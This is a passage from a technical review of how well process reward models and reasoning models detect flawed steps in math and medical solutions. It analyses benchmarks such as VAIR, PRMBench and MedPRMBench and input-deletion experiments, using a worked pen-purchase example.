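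The table partly supports this account. Skywork-PRM-7B, the two EurusPRM models and the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels have the four largest gaps. The EurusPRM models were trained on whole-solution labels, and *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) describes Skywork's scores as estimates of the chance of success. The human-labelled classifier has a gap of less than two points. However, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and the two RLHFlow models have small gaps even though they were also trained on Monte Carlo labels.

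Errors in right-answer solutions can't be much harder to spot in general than errors in wrong-answer solutions, because the classifier trained on human labels finds errors almost equally often in both groups. The errors might also differ a little in how obvious they are, since Zheng's experts could mark a step wrong for a missing justification as well as for a false calculation, and a missing justification need not change the answer.

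Yang and colleagues provide evidence that a right answer isn't enough to win approval. They built two sets of solutions whose final answers were all correct. The solutions in one set had no errors, while those in the other contained errors that the model later noticed and fixed. Three step classifiers accepted these shares:

| Classifier | No errors | Errors later corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
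| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |

A model that checked only the final answer would accept every solution in both sets. Yang's team counts the rejections as mistakes because the solutions recover from their errors, but the rejections do show that something other than the answer affects the scores. The cause may not be the errors, because solutions that backtrack are probably also longer and contain phrases of doubt, and a classifier could be responding to either.

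### Four flaws that leave the answer intact

ProcessBench takes errors as models happen to make them. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, instead planted flaws in correct solutions while keeping the final answer. Their dataset, Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR), contains 1,001 cases built from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench problems, split about evenly between four flaws. Here is how each would look in the pen problem:

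| Flaw | Question | Solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing premise | Omits the 20 dollars | 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8; Answer: 8 |
| Shuffled steps | Unchanged | 20 − 12 = 8; 4 × 3 = 12; Answer: 8 |
| Missing step | Unchanged | 20 − 12 = 8; Answer: 8 |
| Circular argument | Unchanged | The change is 8 dollars because 8 is the amount Ana gets back; Answer: 8 |

Sun's team made the first three by editing the question or the solution, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write the circular arguments in confident academic prose. The shuffling has to break the logic, since a reordered solution can still be valid if no step uses a result before it is derived.

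Two control sets of 861 cases each show how a grader performs when answer and reasoning agree. The first uses the original solutions, in which both are valid. The second uses solutions in which both are invalid, again written by Gemini 3 Flash. The team checked the edited and generated solutions by hand.

Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the two classifiers released by Zhang's team. They took the minimum score over the steps and counted a solution as rejected if that minimum fell below 0.5. The 7B classifier did as follows:

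| Solutions | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| Valid answer, valid reasoning | 79.3% |
| Invalid answer, invalid reasoning | 93.8% |
| Valid answer, invalid reasoning (all four flaws) | 67.8% |
| Circular arguments only | 91% |
| Missing steps only | 49% |

These figures imply that the 7B classifier caught about 65% of the missing premises and shuffled steps combined. Its overall VAIR score of 67.8% was the highest of the four judging models, which included the 72B classifier and two models of other kinds. The 72B classifier had been clearly ahead on the 521 ProcessBench cases, so skill at finding natural errors doesn't seem to carry over fully to these planted ones.

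The 7B classifier also rejects 20.7% of sound solutions. If it would have rejected about the same share of the altered solutions when they were intact, removing an essential step raises the rejection rate by only about 28 points.

The control solutions differ from the VAIR solutions in their reasoning as well as their answers, so the right answers may not fully explain the drop from 93.8% to 67.8%. The control solutions contain arithmetic slips, wrong formulas and misread problems, while the VAIR solutions have gaps and jumbled lines. A classifier may be better at spotting a false calculation than a missing one.

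The intermediate scores suggest that this explains much of the drop. In the wrong-answer control, the average running minimum (the lowest score so far) fell below 0.5 before the halfway point of the solution. The answer line had not yet appeared, so the classifier was usually reacting to an early mistake.

Sun's team also reports that the running minimum stayed above 0.8 on VAIR solutions that fooled the classifier, much as it did on sound solutions. This finding is less informative than it seems, because a solution counts as fooling the classifier only if its minimum never fell below 0.5.

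Convention partly determines how much a solution may leave out. Many teachers would accept "20 − 12 = 8" as the opening line of the pen solution because the source of the 12 is obvious. Sun's team gave human participants and language models a rubric with examples that penalised jumbled steps and invented premises. An ordinary step classifier can't follow a rubric, so some of its "failures" may reflect a looser standard in its training data.

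### Missing context or repaired steps

Sun and colleagues propose two explanations for the step classifiers' failures. One is that the scores depend too little on earlier context. The line "20 − 12 = 8" is correct arithmetic, but it is invalid as a step only because nothing before it establishes the 12 or, in the missing-premise version, the 20. A classifier that mainly checks each line by itself would accept it.

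*ContextPRM* (2025) similarly argues that step classifiers get worse at identifying the relevant earlier logic as solutions grow longer. The context explanation also fits the pattern in detection across flaws. The 7B classifier catches most circular arguments, which are visibly empty even when read one line at a time.

But this classifier does use some context. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question and left the solution alone, its score fell by 0.85 on average. It apparently detects conflicts between the solution and the question much more reliably than it detects missing information. In the missing-premise case, the question doesn't include how much Ana paid, so the 20 in the solution doesn't contradict anything.

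The other explanation is that Monte Carlo estimation labels invalid steps "correct" because a strong model can repair them. If a solution skips "4 × 3 = 12", a model continuing from the next line can still reach the correct answer, 8. Nearly every continuation succeeds, so the step would be labeled "correct" even with a stricter threshold. A false calculation is more likely to be caught, because many continuations inherit the mistake.

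This explanation is incomplete for the two classifiers that Sun's team tested. Zhang's team had filtered the classifiers' training data with a language-model judge, so an invalid step kept a "correct" label only if the judge missed the flaw too. The judge may have missed such flaws, but Sun's team didn't test it on VAIR.

A simpler possibility is that the classifiers' training data contained few such flaws. Qwen models wrote the training solutions in order, for problems with known answers. Randomly shuffled lines must be rare in that data, and questions with a deleted premise even rarer, so the classifiers could learn little about these flaws from either kind of label.

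The three explanations predict different results. If the labels are the cause, a classifier trained on human labels should do much better on shuffled and missing steps than one trained on Monte Carlo labels. If the cause is that such flaws are rare in the training data, both classifiers should do badly until someone adds more examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd would suit this comparison because they share a base model, but Sun and colleagues didn't include them.

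### Reasoning models and people

Sun's main experiments concern large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before giving a verdict. All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. They also did well on both control sets, yet their accuracy fell sharply on VAIR:

| Grader | Correct verdicts on VAIR |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People | 74.5% |
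| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| GPT o1 | 25.2% |

The human figure comes from 195 adults in the United States, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of their problems, and their accuracy at grading VAIR was only about six points lower. They were also near chance on missing steps, which supports the suspicion that judging this flaw is partly a matter of taste. Their problems all came from grade-school mathematics, while the models also graded competition problems, so the table's comparison somewhat favors people.

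The step classifier beats GPT-5, but it accepted only 79.3% of the sound solutions, while each reasoning model accepted at least 90.5%. Much of the classifier's advantage could come from rejecting more solutions of every kind.

Sun and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' failures partly to answer confirmation bias. A model often solves the problem itself, finds that the solution has the same answer, and then overlooks or excuses the flaw. In one case, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that the stops are 25 miles apart without using the 15. DeepSeek-R1 noted the omission but assumed that the student had done the subtraction mentally, and gave full marks.

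To test whether the answer plays a causal role, the team replaced the model's internal representation of it. They copied VAIR solutions that the model had wrongly accepted, raising the final answer by one and changing nothing else. They ran the model on each copy and saved its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original solution and replaced the activations at the answer with the saved ones. The model thus received the original text but processed the answer as if it were the wrong number.

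Replacing the activations in every layer changed the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" in 52.2% to 85.6% of cases, depending on the model. Editing the answer in the text had a similar effect. Replacing the activations in a single layer still changed 14.2% to 47.2% of verdicts.

Sun's team ran this experiment on four open reasoning models (GPT-oss-20B and three Qwen3 models) but no step classifiers, so it provides no direct evidence that step classifiers have the same bias.

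Even for reasoning models, the result shows less than the flip rates suggest, because a solution with a wrong final answer is incorrect and any competent grader should change its verdict. In one published example, the patched model rejects an algebra solution because a coefficient should be 21 instead of 22. It found the planted wrong answer but did not object to the circular reasoning.

Other results from the same study are better evidence that the models fail to act on flaws they can detect. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether the reasoning was valid. For shuffled steps, the probe on GPT-oss-20B was right 84.0% of the time, while the model's own verdicts were right only 22.8% of the time. This doesn't prove that the right answer caused the gap.

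### Changing only the answer line

An ordinary step classifier may have a related bias, even though it can't confirm the answer first and then go back and accept a faulty earlier line. It starts from a language model that can solve many of these problems, so it might compute the expected answer internally and raise its score when that number appears. The number often appears before the answer line, as in solution B, where the second line, "20 − 14 = 8", already contains the right answer.

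Judge labels can also teach the classifier to reward invalid steps. If a judge grades an early step more leniently because the final answer is right, the classifier learns to score such steps highly, even without seeing the answer.

The obvious test is to keep every step fixed, change only the final answer and compare the scores. No published study appears to have done this with an ordinary step classifier. Tiwari's benchmark has eight kinds of edit, including rewording, reordering and changes to the question, but none changes only the answer. *EST-PRM* (2026) adds steps, changes positions and alters expressions of confidence. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) comes closest, by deleting all the steps and leaving only the answer box.

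Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, changed the answer lines in finished solutions, then had ordinary language models read the solutions and state the answer. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in the 7-billion-parameter models. The effect was much weaker in larger models, and a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. Garcia suggests that process reward models may also reward a stated answer more than the reasoning, but doesn't test any.

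For a step classifier, the swap would have to include flawed solutions. Changing the answer in a sound solution should lower the last score for almost any classifier, including one that merely checks whether the last line matches the line before it. The table shows the last-line score that three idealised classifiers would give in the pen problem:

| Steps before the answer line | Answer line | Perfect step classifier | Answer checker | Consistency checker |
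| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 3 = 14; 20 − 14 = 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 × 3 = 14; 20 − 14 = 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The answer checker, the consistency checker and the perfect step classifier agree when the reasoning is sound. When it is flawed, the answer checker scores 8 above 6, the consistency checker scores 6 above 8, and the perfect step classifier rejects both. A perfect value estimator would match the answer checker on this line, so the swap doesn't distinguish those two.

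## Errors inserted into sound solutions: PRMBench and its medical successor

Sun's team inserted flaws that did not change the final answer. *PRMBench*, which Song and colleagues released in January 2025, covers a wider range of errors, many of which change the answer. It requires the model to judge every step, whereas ProcessBench only requires it to find the first wrong one.

Song's team took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to include a specified kind of error. The labels come from GPT-4o's own list of the steps it made wrong. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases and 83,456 labelled steps. On average, a solution has 13.4 steps, 2.1 of them wrong, and the first error comes at about step 8.

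The table gives an invented example of each category, based on the pen problem. The last two columns show how many of each category's wrong steps Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and GPT-4o found.

| Category | Example | Qwen 72B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant step | After 4 × 3 = 12: "Let's check: 4 × 3 = 12." | 5.4% | 70.4% |
| Circular argument | "Suppose the change is 8. Then she spent 12, so the change is 8." | 22.8% | 66.2% |
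| Claim against the facts | "The shop adds a fee of 2 dollars, so she pays 14." | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Contradiction between steps | After 4 × 3 = 12: "20 − 13 = 7." | 54.5% | 74.3% |
| Rule from the wrong domain | "Prices compound, so the pens cost 3⁴ = 81." | 58.7% | 80.4% |
| Confident falsehood | "Without any doubt, 4 × 3 = 14." | 64.1% | 56.5% |
| Missing condition | The question prices only three of the pens, but the solution still uses 4 × 3. | 24.1% | 34.7% |
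| Deceptive step | "She pays 20 dollars for 4 pens, so each costs 5." | 44.3% | 39.3% |
| Second correct solution | 20 − 3 − 3 − 3 − 3 = 8 | no errors | no errors |

The last category tests whether a model accepts an unfamiliar but sound solution. It contains no wrong steps, so a model can score well by approving everything. MetaMath-13B, a general mathematics model, scored 99.5 there but found only 6.3% of the wrong steps in the whole benchmark.

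### How the score works

PRMScore is the mean of two F1 values, one for identifying wrong steps and one for identifying correct steps. Each F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of such steps that the model identifies) and precision (the share of its identifications that are right).

Suppose 160 of 1,000 steps are wrong, which is about the proportion in PRMBench. A model that approves every step is right 84% of the time. Its F1 on correct steps is 2 × 840 / (2 × 840 + 160), or 91.3%. It finds no wrong steps, so its F1 on those is zero, and its PRMScore, the average of the two, is 45.7.

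Here are that model and a coin flip alongside some of the published results:

| Grader | Wrong steps found | Right steps accepted | F1, wrong steps | F1, right steps | PRMScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything (calculated) | 0% | 100% | 0 | 91.3 | 45.7 |
| Coin flip (calculated) | 50% | 50% | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 61.1% | 51.5% | 29.2 | 64.9 | 47.0 |
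| ReasonEval-7B | 21.2% | 95.5% | 29.3 | 90.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.6% | 95.4% | 39.4 | 91.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 82.9% | 46.7 | 86.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 38.7% | 93.8% | 45.1 | 91.4 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 49.8% | 89.0% | 47.8 | 89.7 | 68.8 |

*PRMBench* lists random guessing at 50.0 and reports that some models score lower. But because so few steps are wrong, a coin flip should score about 43.5, so Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B is slightly better than chance.

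The 72B Qwen model was the best step classifier, less than a point behind the best prompted models, Gemini 2.0 Thinking and OpenAI's o1-mini. Both of those scored 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on a sample of only 394 cases. Three volunteers who judged a 450-case sample scored 83.8, which is 15 points higher. However, the volunteers' score matches the average of the three broad category scores, whereas the models' overall scores pool all the steps. Averaged the same way, Gemini's score would be 71.1, which narrows the gap to about 13 points.

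The labels cause a more serious problem. Under the prefix convention, every step after an error counts as wrong, but in PRMBench later steps can count as right. Consider a classifier that always catches the first error and then rejects the rest of the solution. It would reject about 6.6 steps per solution on average, but only 2.1 of them are labeled wrong, so its PRMScore would be about 62. It would score below the 72B Qwen classifier despite making no mistakes under the prefix convention.

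### Most classifiers approve too much

ReasonEval-7B and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B both accept at least 95% of correct steps but detect only 21.2% and 13.0% of wrong ones, respectively. Song's team describes this as a bias towards positive rewards. It may arise partly because the training data contains more correct steps than wrong ones.

The bias is common but not universal. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B rejects almost half of the correct steps, perhaps partly because its value estimates stay low after an error. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that GenPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning before judging, accepts only 52.3% of correct steps but catches 73.9% of incorrect ones.

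The cutoff that turns scores into verdicts may also cause a bias in either direction. If a classifier scores correct steps at about 0.9 and wrong ones at about 0.6, a cutoff of 0.5 marks both as correct, even though the scores separate them well. Best-of-N and search use the scores themselves, so this kind of leniency need not harm them.

### What the missed errors suggest

The 72B Qwen classifier misses nearly all redundant steps, but this is weak evidence of a shortcut. Repeating a true calculation does not make the reasoning invalid, and *PRMBench* itself says that redundancy does not affect correctness, so a classifier trained to judge validity should accept most of these steps.

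Circular arguments and missing conditions are more informative. The classifier's low detection rates on these errors are consistent with Sun's suggestion that step classifiers rely too little on context.

The categories also differ in where the errors begin. Circular arguments begin at step 4.9 on average and missing conditions at step 6.2, while confident falsehoods, which the classifier finds most often, begin at step 11.4. Some step classifiers detect later errors more easily, so position may explain part of the pattern. Comparing different kinds of error at the same step would separate the effect of error type from that of position.

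The 7B Qwen classifier rejected 91% of the circular solutions in Sun's VAIR dataset but only 16.3% of the circular steps in PRMBench. The measures differ, since one bad step is enough to reject a VAIR solution, but the gap is still large. VAIR's circular arguments are written in confident academic prose, whereas a published PRMBench example is ordinary algebra that assumes the result and then "verifies" it. The classifier may therefore be responding to the prose more than to the circularity.

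### A medical classifier that rejects too much

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different Zheng from the lead author of ProcessBench) adapted the method to medical reasoning. It kept the three broad categories but expanded the list of errors to 14, with additions such as skipping a safety check and inventing a test result. In one altered solution, the reasoning relies on an invented blood test and still reaches the right diagnosis.

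The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a sound solution and an altered one, and 113,910 labelled steps in all. Three language models alternated in generating the errors, a text comparison identified the changed steps, and 86 physicians reviewed the data. When two physicians independently labelled the same 1,000 altered solutions, they agreed on 84.7% of steps, so some of these judgments are hard even for experts.

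Results on the altered solutions show how misleading a detection rate can be:

| Grader | Wrong steps found | Right steps accepted | PRMScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |
| Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 31.7% | 94.5% | 62.7 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |

Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 is a released medical step classifier. About 37% of the steps in the altered solutions are wrong, so among 1,000 steps the classifier would correctly reject about 313 and wrongly reject about 376, which means more than half of its rejections are false alarms. A model that rejected the same number of steps at random would score about 45, so the classifier does respond to errors, but much less than its 83.8% accuracy on wrong steps suggests.

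The label convention may explain much of this. A classifier that caught every first error and rejected everything afterwards would accept only about 39% of the right steps in these solutions, almost the same as Med-PRM-Reward's 39.9%. The published results also show that Med-PRM-Reward rejects 65.8% of first errors, which implies that it rejects roughly 90% of later ones. This could be because its scores fall after an error and stay low, or because they fall as the solution goes on. Running it on the 6,500 unaltered solutions would help distinguish these explanations, because those solutions should contain no errors.

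Comparing how many wrong steps two models find is fairer when both accept the same share of right steps. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison on PRMBench with Qwen3-8B, a general model, before and after training it on their medical data. At its original cutoff, the untrained model found 97.5% of the wrong steps but accepted only 10.0% of the right ones. When they moved the cutoff so that it accepted about 98% of the right steps, it found 7.6% of the wrong ones. The trained model found 24.7% at the same acceptance rate.

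False alarms and missed errors also do different amounts of harm. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* considers Best-of-N with a model that accepts or rejects each solution. If a share p of solutions is correct and the model accepts all of those plus a share α of the wrong ones, the chance of choosing a correct solution approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α) as N grows. With p = 0.4 and α = 0.3, that limit is 69%. If the model instead rejects some correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, the chance approaches 100%, though this takes more samples. Over-rejection is therefore less harmful in principle, but Med-PRM-Reward still misses 16% of wrong steps, so it falls short of that ideal case.

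### Recognising an insertion by its style

The main objection to both benchmarks is that a language model wrote the errors. These errors may differ in style from the surrounding steps, so a classifier could learn to spot them without following the reasoning. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* gives this as a reason not to train on synthetic edits.

Some PRMBench errors are easy to recognise from their wording. One published step begins "Incorrectly substitute", and another altered solution mentions "the mistake" in its final line. In another example, a confidently stated false claim appears alongside the admission "I must have miscalculated earlier". A classifier could react to any of these phrases without checking the mathematics.

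Song's team says it controlled for style, but its main check was a human review of 10% of the cases. Five volunteers judged whether each altered solution was a plausible solution path containing the intended error, and whether it differed from the original. More than 92% of the cases met the first criterion and more than 98% met the second. This review does not rule out stylistic cues, because people can miss subtle regularities that a classifier would learn.

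The objection is weaker for the Qwen and Math-Shepherd classifiers in the PRMBench comparison, because they learned from models' ordinary attempts at problems and had little opportunity to learn how GPT-4o inserts errors. They also miss many of the inserted errors. GPT-4o's style could even make errors harder to detect, if its fluent writing makes a wrong step look convincing.

A separate concern is that classifiers trained on PRM800K may already be familiar with the original solutions in *PRMBench*, which builds on that dataset. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes these classifiers from its PRMBench comparison for this reason. But familiarity doesn't seem to guarantee a high score. Zheng and colleagues measured 58.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, seven points below the 7B classifier that the Qwen team released.

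The style objection matters much more for a classifier trained on inserted errors. Zheng and colleagues trained one from Qwen3-8B. It scores 86.6 on MedPRMBench, identifying 75.7% of the wrong steps and accepting 95.2% of the right ones. They ran several checks on what it had learned.

One check grouped the altered solutions by whether an expert or a language model had written the original. The classifier found 81.3% of the wrong steps in the expert-written group and 69.1% in the model-written group. The team takes this as evidence that the task isn't just recognising corrupted machine text. But a machine-written insertion should stand out more among human-written steps, so a classifier that relied on style should also do better on the expert-written group. Four of six prompted models, none trained on these insertions, also did better on that group, so differences in the medical content may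 also play a part.

A more direct check used a simple word-frequency classifier that saw one step at a time, without the question or any other steps. The team matched right and wrong steps on source, position and length, so those cues could not help. Given one right and one wrong step, this classifier would score the right one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The words that predict the label may reflect medical content as well as style, and the test doesn't show which words the main classifier uses.

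Performance on natural errors is better evidence that the classifier learned more than style. Training without any mathematical step labels raised the medical classifier's ProcessBench score from 10.8 to 55.3, and style learned from medical insertions is unlikely to explain that gain. But a Llama model given the same training scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench, despite a slightly higher MedPRMBench score of 87.2. A high score on inserted errors is therefore a poor predictor of how well a classifier will find natural ones, at least in another subject.

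The most worrying result is that the medical classifier kept the same verdict on 96.7% of steps when each question was replaced with an unrelated one from the same source and the solution was left unchanged. It kept 96.6% of its verdicts even on steps that were wrong because they ignored the patient's circumstances. Solutions often repeat facts from the question, so the classifier may still be checking steps against one another, but it is much harder to argue that it checks them against the patient described in the question.

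## Scores after the question, the words or half the steps are deleted

When Zheng and colleagues gave their medical classifier the wrong question, nearly all of its verdicts stayed the same. Xu, Dong and colleagues at Salesforce had run a similar test on mathematics classifiers in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (February 2025). They deleted or changed one part of the input at a time and measured how much the score changed.

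They sampled 32 solutions per question and scored each one before and after the edit, taking the score of its last remaining step as the solution's score. They measured the change as |r − r*|, where r is the score before the edit and r* the score after it.

The table shows the scores an ideal step classifier would give two of the pen solutions before and after each of the six edits. Solution A is correct, and solution C is wrong only in its answer line.

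| Edit | What the classifier receives | A (1 before) | C (0 before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No question | All three lines | No clear right score | 0 |
| Wrong question | An unrelated question and all three lines | 0 | 0 |
| New numbers in the question | "7 pens at 5 dollars each" and all three lines | 0 | 0 |
| Second half of the steps only | The question, 20 − 12 = 8, and the answer | 0 or 1, depending on whether the 12 needs a source | 0 |
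| First half of the steps only | The question and 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer only | The question and the answer | 1, if a bare answer is acceptable | 0 |

A large change is therefore sometimes the right response. A's score should fall sharply when the question's numbers change, and C's should rise from 0 to 1 when the bad answer line is removed. |r − r*| measures how much the score depends on a part of the input, but not whether the new score is wrong, because it ignores the direction of the change and pools right and wrong solutions.

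The published distributions cover only one pair of models: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct generated the solutions and Skywork-PRM-1.5B scored them. Removing the question generally changed the score least. Cutting the last half of the steps often changed it more than cutting the first half, and leaving only the answer changed it more than any other deletion. Among the edits to the question, swapping it had a moderate effect and changing its numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K.

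### Choosing solutions from edited inputs

Xu's team also ran Best-of-N on some of the edited inputs, which shows whether the scores remain useful. They tested two Skywork classifiers on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. On solutions from a much weaker Llama model with 1 billion parameters, they tested RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B and an outcome reward model from the same family. These are average accuracies over four benchmarks, with 16 candidates for the Skywork models and 8 for the others:

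| Input | Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Skywork-PRM-7B | RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama outcome model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline without selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Everything | 66.5 | 67.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| No question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Wrong question | 65.4 | 64.5 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| Second half of the steps only | 65.5 | 66.4 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps only | 64.6 | 65.5 | 29.7 | 32.6 |

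(Two of the averages printed for Skywork-PRM-7B don't match the benchmark scores beside them. The table has the recomputed values, 64.5 instead of 64.7 for the wrong question and 65.5 instead of 64.5 for the first half.)

The team emphasises the result in the first column, where accuracy is 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. But the Qwen model already solves most of these problems, so selection adds only 2.1 points even with the question, and the 0.4-point drop is just under a fifth of that gain. The drop is also too small to interpret. Without the question, accuracy rose on MATH500 and OlympiadBench and fell on GSM8K and Minerva Math. Four more correct answers on Minerva Math would erase the drop in the average.

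The Llama results are more informative because selection adds 8 to 10 points there. Without the question, the step classifier loses about a quarter of its gain and the outcome model loses almost 30%. On GSM8K alone, the step classifier's accuracy falls from 69.1% to 64.6%. So the question matters more than the Skywork result suggests, though these models can still choose fairly well without it.

These results also count against the simple claim that step classifiers use only the answer. A pure answer checker would choose the same solutions without the first half of the steps, and would have no basis for choosing without the last half. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B does worse without the first half. Given only the first half, it still beats the baseline by 4.9 points, which is 60% of its full gain. A few short solutions may already contain the answer at the halfway point, but that is unlikely to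 explain a gain this large. The apparent difficulty of the question can't explain it either, since all eight candidates answer the same question.

The smaller Skywork model looks more like an answer checker, because its advantage almost vanishes when the last half of the steps is deleted. But a strong solver may make more of its mistakes late, and the study didn't test the Skywork classifiers on the Llama solutions, so either the solver or the classifier could explain the drop.

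The answer-only edit would have been the most direct test, but the team reports only a large change in score for it, with no Best-of-N results. An answer checker's score should not change at all, so this appears to be more evidence that the steps matter. The effect was greatest on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which would make sense because their problems are harder, and a classifier that can't work out the answer itself needs the steps as evidence.

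A bare answer box looks very different from the solutions these models were trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised the same problem for image classifiers, whose performance may drop after a deletion either because information was lost or because the input is unfamiliar. Half-solutions are less affected because process reward models routinely score unfinished solutions. The first half of a solution is therefore normal input, although a second half without its beginning is not.

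Xu's team also compared how Skywork-PRM-1.5B ranked the candidates before and after each edit, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Removing the question changed the ranking least. The correlation increased as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 32, which the team interprets as greater stability in larger sets. Some increase is to be expected anyway, because Spearman's correlation is lower on average in small samples. For normally distributed scores with a true correlation of 0.8, it averages about 0.67 with 4 candidates and 0.77 with 32.

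### No question and the wrong question

Deleting the question removes much less information than it seems to, because a solution usually restates its question. A typical first line would be "Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each, so she spends 4 × 3 = 12 dollars." Even the bare formulas in solution A contain all three numbers from the problem. This weakens the case for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that people have overestimated the role of the question.

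Without the question, a reward model can't tell when a solution has misread it. If a solution wrongly has Ana pay with 50 dollars but correctly subtracts 12, the mistake is visible only by comparison with the question. Removing the question should therefore make scores less accurate mostly for solutions that misread it. A 1-billion-parameter model probably misreads questions more often than a larger model specialised in mathematics, which might explain why the question mattered more for the Llama solutions. Sorting the solutions by type of error would test this.

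The wrong-question results are harder to reconcile with the claim that the question matters little. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scores 31.1% with no question and 23.2% with a wrong one. A classifier that ignored the question would score the same in both cases, so this model must be using the question when there is one.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, make this argument explicitly about a different kind of grader. Their model answers yes or no to whether a piece of formal logic correctly translates a word problem. They measured how well its scores separate correct translations from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

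| Input | Separation |
| --- | --- |
| Problem and translation | 0.960 |
| Translation only | 0.781 |
| Wrong problem and translation | 0.532 |
| Problem only | 0.521 |

Singh's team considers the gap between 0.781 and 0.532 the best evidence that the model compares the translation with the problem. But the 0.781 also means that many bad translations look bad on their own. An earlier version of the model, trained without a set of deliberately subtle errors, relied even more on the translation alone and scored 0.859 without the problem. Mathematics classifiers probably also use the question when it is there but can do much of the task without it.

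Two of the wrong-question averages are below the baseline, which could happen even if the classifiers don't prefer bad solutions. Every candidate is wrong for an unrelated question, so even an ideal classifier would score them all near 0 and choose among them more or less at random. A random sample from a small model is often worse than its single most likely answer, so random choice would fall below the baseline if the team used the most likely answers to produce it.

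Classifiers differ in how much their scores depend on the question. Skywork-PRM-1.5B kept about half of its small gain when given the wrong question, while Skywork-PRM-7B kept almost none. Tiwari and colleagues later found that swapping the question sharply lowered Skywork-PRM-7B's scores but left most of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores high. The medical classifier behaves more like the Qwen model.

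Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, give a general reason to swap part of an input rather than delete it. A model may react to a missing part simply because it has never seen such an input. They replace the part with one from another example and count only cases where the model's original verdict should change. For a step classifier, that would mean counting only solutions it had first accepted, because a rejected solution should stay rejected. Xu's absolute changes mix accepted and rejected solutions.

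### Numbers that agree

Changing the numbers in the question moved Skywork-PRM-1.5B's score more than substituting an unrelated question did, which is the most interesting result for the consistency interpretation. An ideal classifier would treat the two edits alike for a correct solution, since both make the solution wrong. The model apparently reacts more strongly to a direct conflict between numbers. Perhaps an unrelated question has less influence on the score, which then depends more on the solution alone.

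Still, a valid solution has to agree with the question. If pens cost 5 dollars in the question, a solution that uses a price of 3 dollars is wrong, and its score should drop. The number edit both makes the numbers disagree and makes the reasoning invalid, so it can't show which of the two the classifier detected.

The two come apart in other solutions to the pen problem:

| Solution | Numbers match the question and earlier steps | Valid |
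| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 × 3 = 60; 60 − 4 = 56 | Yes | No |
| Two pens cost 6 dollars; 2 × 6 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8 | No, the 6 is new | Yes |
| 4 × 5 = 20; 20 − 20 = 0 | No, the 5 is new | No |

A classifier that only traced numbers would accept the nonsense in the second row and be less confident about the third. Xu's edits don't produce either case, so the study doesn't show whether the reward model works this way. The score evidently depends on the steps, but it may depend more on whether their numbers match than on whether the reasoning is sound.

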